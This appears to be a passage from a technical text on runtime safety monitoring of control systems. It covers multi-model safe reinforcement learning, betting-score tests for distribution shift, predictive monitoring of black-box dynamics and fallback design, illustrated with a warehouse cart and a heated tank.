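If the engineer is unsure which model is right, the controller can start with several and rule some out as it runs. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, Fulton and Platzer (2019) give the controller a set of models, each with a proof of which actions are safe under it. At every step, the controller chooses only actions that are safe under all the remaining models, then drops any model that the observed transition contradicts. A second version of the algorithm prioritizes actions whose results will distinguish between models.

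The cart could start with two models, one for a dry floor and one for a wet floor. Until it can rule out the wet-floor model, it begins braking at 1.9 m, which is far enough on a wet floor. If one step of full braking slows it by 0.2 m/s, it can drop that model and wait until 1.6 m to brake. Starting with both models is safer than using an ordinary monitor, with which the cart would start with the dry-floor model and brake earlier only after an alarm.

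Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never enters an unsafe state if the initial set of models contains an accurate one. They tested the method in a simulation of one car following another, where an unknown factor changes the effect of the follower's acceleration commands. Over 1,000 training episodes, each with a new random factor, the car never crashed. With their earlier method, it crashed 204 times.

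The simulation shows that the car can drive reasonably well while it is still cautious, but its set of models always included the correct one. If the cart's brakes slow it by only 1 m/s per second, neither of its two models is accurate and the proof does not apply. The first braking step would contradict both models, but by then the cart might be only 1.9 m from an obstacle and need 2.5 m to stop. The method also requires at least one action that is safe under every remaining model, so adding models to the set can leave the controller with no permitted action.

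### Detecting a change in the data

Conformal prediction assumes that the calibration errors and the new errors are exchangeable. Data can refute this assumption too. If 99 calibration errors and one new error are exchangeable, the new one has a 1% chance of being the largest. Under the same assumption, the chance that the first five new errors are all larger than the 99 calibration errors is about 1 in 92 million.

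An engineer who repeats a test with a 1% false-alarm rate after every run will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. A betting score, which starts at 1, avoids this problem. After each run, the engineer multiplies the score by 1.5 if the new error is in the upper half of all the errors so far, and by 0.5 if it is in the lower half. An error exactly in the middle leaves the score unchanged. If the errors are exchangeable, the bets are fair, and the probability that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however many runs the engineer makes.

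If a worn heater produces twelve upper-half errors in a row, the score rises to about 130 and the engineer can reject exchangeability. But this takes twelve runs, and an accident could happen during the first one. The score also responds only to the change the engineer bet on, so if errors become smaller on average but are occasionally enormous, the score could fall. After deliberately changing the controller, the engineer should collect new calibration data without waiting for a test to fail.

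### Predicting a violation from recent motion

Another kind of monitor predicts danger without checking a declared assumption. Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, fit a polynomial to the last few states and extend it into the future. Suppose a car's last three distances from a wall were 2.00, 1.90 and 1.78 m. At its latest speed, 0.12 m per step, it would reach the wall in about 15 steps. But the car is speeding up, covering 0.02 m more in each step than in the one before. The polynomial accounts for this and predicts a collision in about nine steps.

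Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that was supposed to stay at least 0.5 m from the edges of the track. Some of its controllers followed a planned path, and others steered towards the largest gap. The last column of the table is calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Controllers | How far ahead | Violations detected | False alarms, share of safe steps | Share of warnings that were correct |
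|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following | 0.5 s | 99.9% | 1.4% | 88% |
| Path-following | 1 s | 99.1% | 9.9% | 51% |
| Gap-seeking | 0.5 s | 99.3% | 5.4% | 73% |
| Gap-seeking | 1 s | 99.7% | 26.2% | 36% |

A simpler monitor, which assumes the car keeps its current velocity, detected only 80.8% of violations by the gap-seeking controllers at half a second, though it gave fewer false alarms. In a simulation of an F-16 fighter, the polynomial monitor missed no violations and gave false alarms in 0.06% of steps.

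These are good results for a method that needs no model of the machine. But the figures count simulation steps, and one departure from the safe region can last many steps, so they don't show how many separate departures came without warning. The gap-seeking controllers steer less smoothly, which makes their motion harder to predict. Henzinger and colleagues prove a bound on the prediction error, but the bound requires smooth motion and known bounds on the trajectory's derivatives. If the tank starts at 0.55 and jumps to 1.2 in one step, the monitor has no earlier motion to extrapolate from.

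### Late alarms and fallbacks

A correct alarm doesn't help if no safe action remains. Suppose the cart brakes hard on the wet floor for the first time when it is travelling at 2 m/s towards an obstacle that its sensor shows to be 1.6 m away. The monitor detects the weak braking after a tenth of a second, but the brakes are already fully on. In the worst case, the cart hits the obstacle at about 0.8 m/s. Mitsch and Platzer distinguish this from a bad command, which a monitor can discard before it has any physical effect.

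The fallback also relies on assumptions. Limiting the cart to 1 m/s works on a wet floor. On ice, the brakes might slow the cart by only 0.3 m/s every second, and it would need almost 2 m to stop. Mitsch and Platzer guarantee a fallback's safety only if the real system's deviation from the model is bounded, and note that no guarantee is possible otherwise. A fallback that uses the same brakes or sensors as the main controller can also fail for the same reason as that controller.

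One remedy is to test the assumption early. The cart could brake fully for one step at the start of each aisle, while the nearest obstacle is still at least 3 m away. It would travel at most about 0.6 m during the test, including the delay. If the brakes prove weak, the cart can start its next stop 1.9 m from the obstacle. The test makes each trip slightly slower, and it doesn't reveal a puddle farther along the aisle.

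The monitor can also warn staff before the declared limit is broken. Smith and Doyle suggest tracking the smallest noise and perturbation that explain the latest data, because a gradual rise may indicate wear and a sudden jump may indicate a failure. If successive stops show the cart's braking falling from 2.6 to 2.4 and then 2.2 m/s², maintenance staff can replace the brake pads before braking falls to the declared limit of 2. The certificate remains valid down to about 1.8 m/s², which leaves a little more time. Mitsch's *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* proposes a related check for controllers trained in simulation, which compares the safety margins seen in training with those seen in operation. A difference could reveal unfamiliar conditions before anything goes wrong, though this is so far only a proposal. Earlier warnings generally bring more false alarms, as with the racing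 car, and staff who get too many may start to ignore them.

Tests of individual parts can provide evidence that records of the whole machine lack. The physical argument for the tank's slope limit assumed that its relay doesn't stick. An engineer can switch the relay 10,000 times on a bench, which is far easier than trying the tank at every temperature. If it never sticks, and the trials are independent and resemble normal use, the engineer can be 95% confident that it sticks less than about three times in 10,000. At 100 switchings a day, this still allows up to a 3% chance of a stuck relay each day. Showing with the same confidence that the daily chance is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 30 million switchings without a failure, or nearly a year at one per second.

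It may be easier to make the assumption less important. A thermal fuse that cuts the heater's power at 0.95 doesn't depend on the relay or the controller. It also responds continuously, so it could interrupt a temperature rise from 0.55 to 1.2, whereas a monitor that reads the thermometer once per step would record only the final temperature. The engineer would still have to show that the fuse acts quickly enough and that the heat left in the heater cannot warm the water from 0.95 to above 1.
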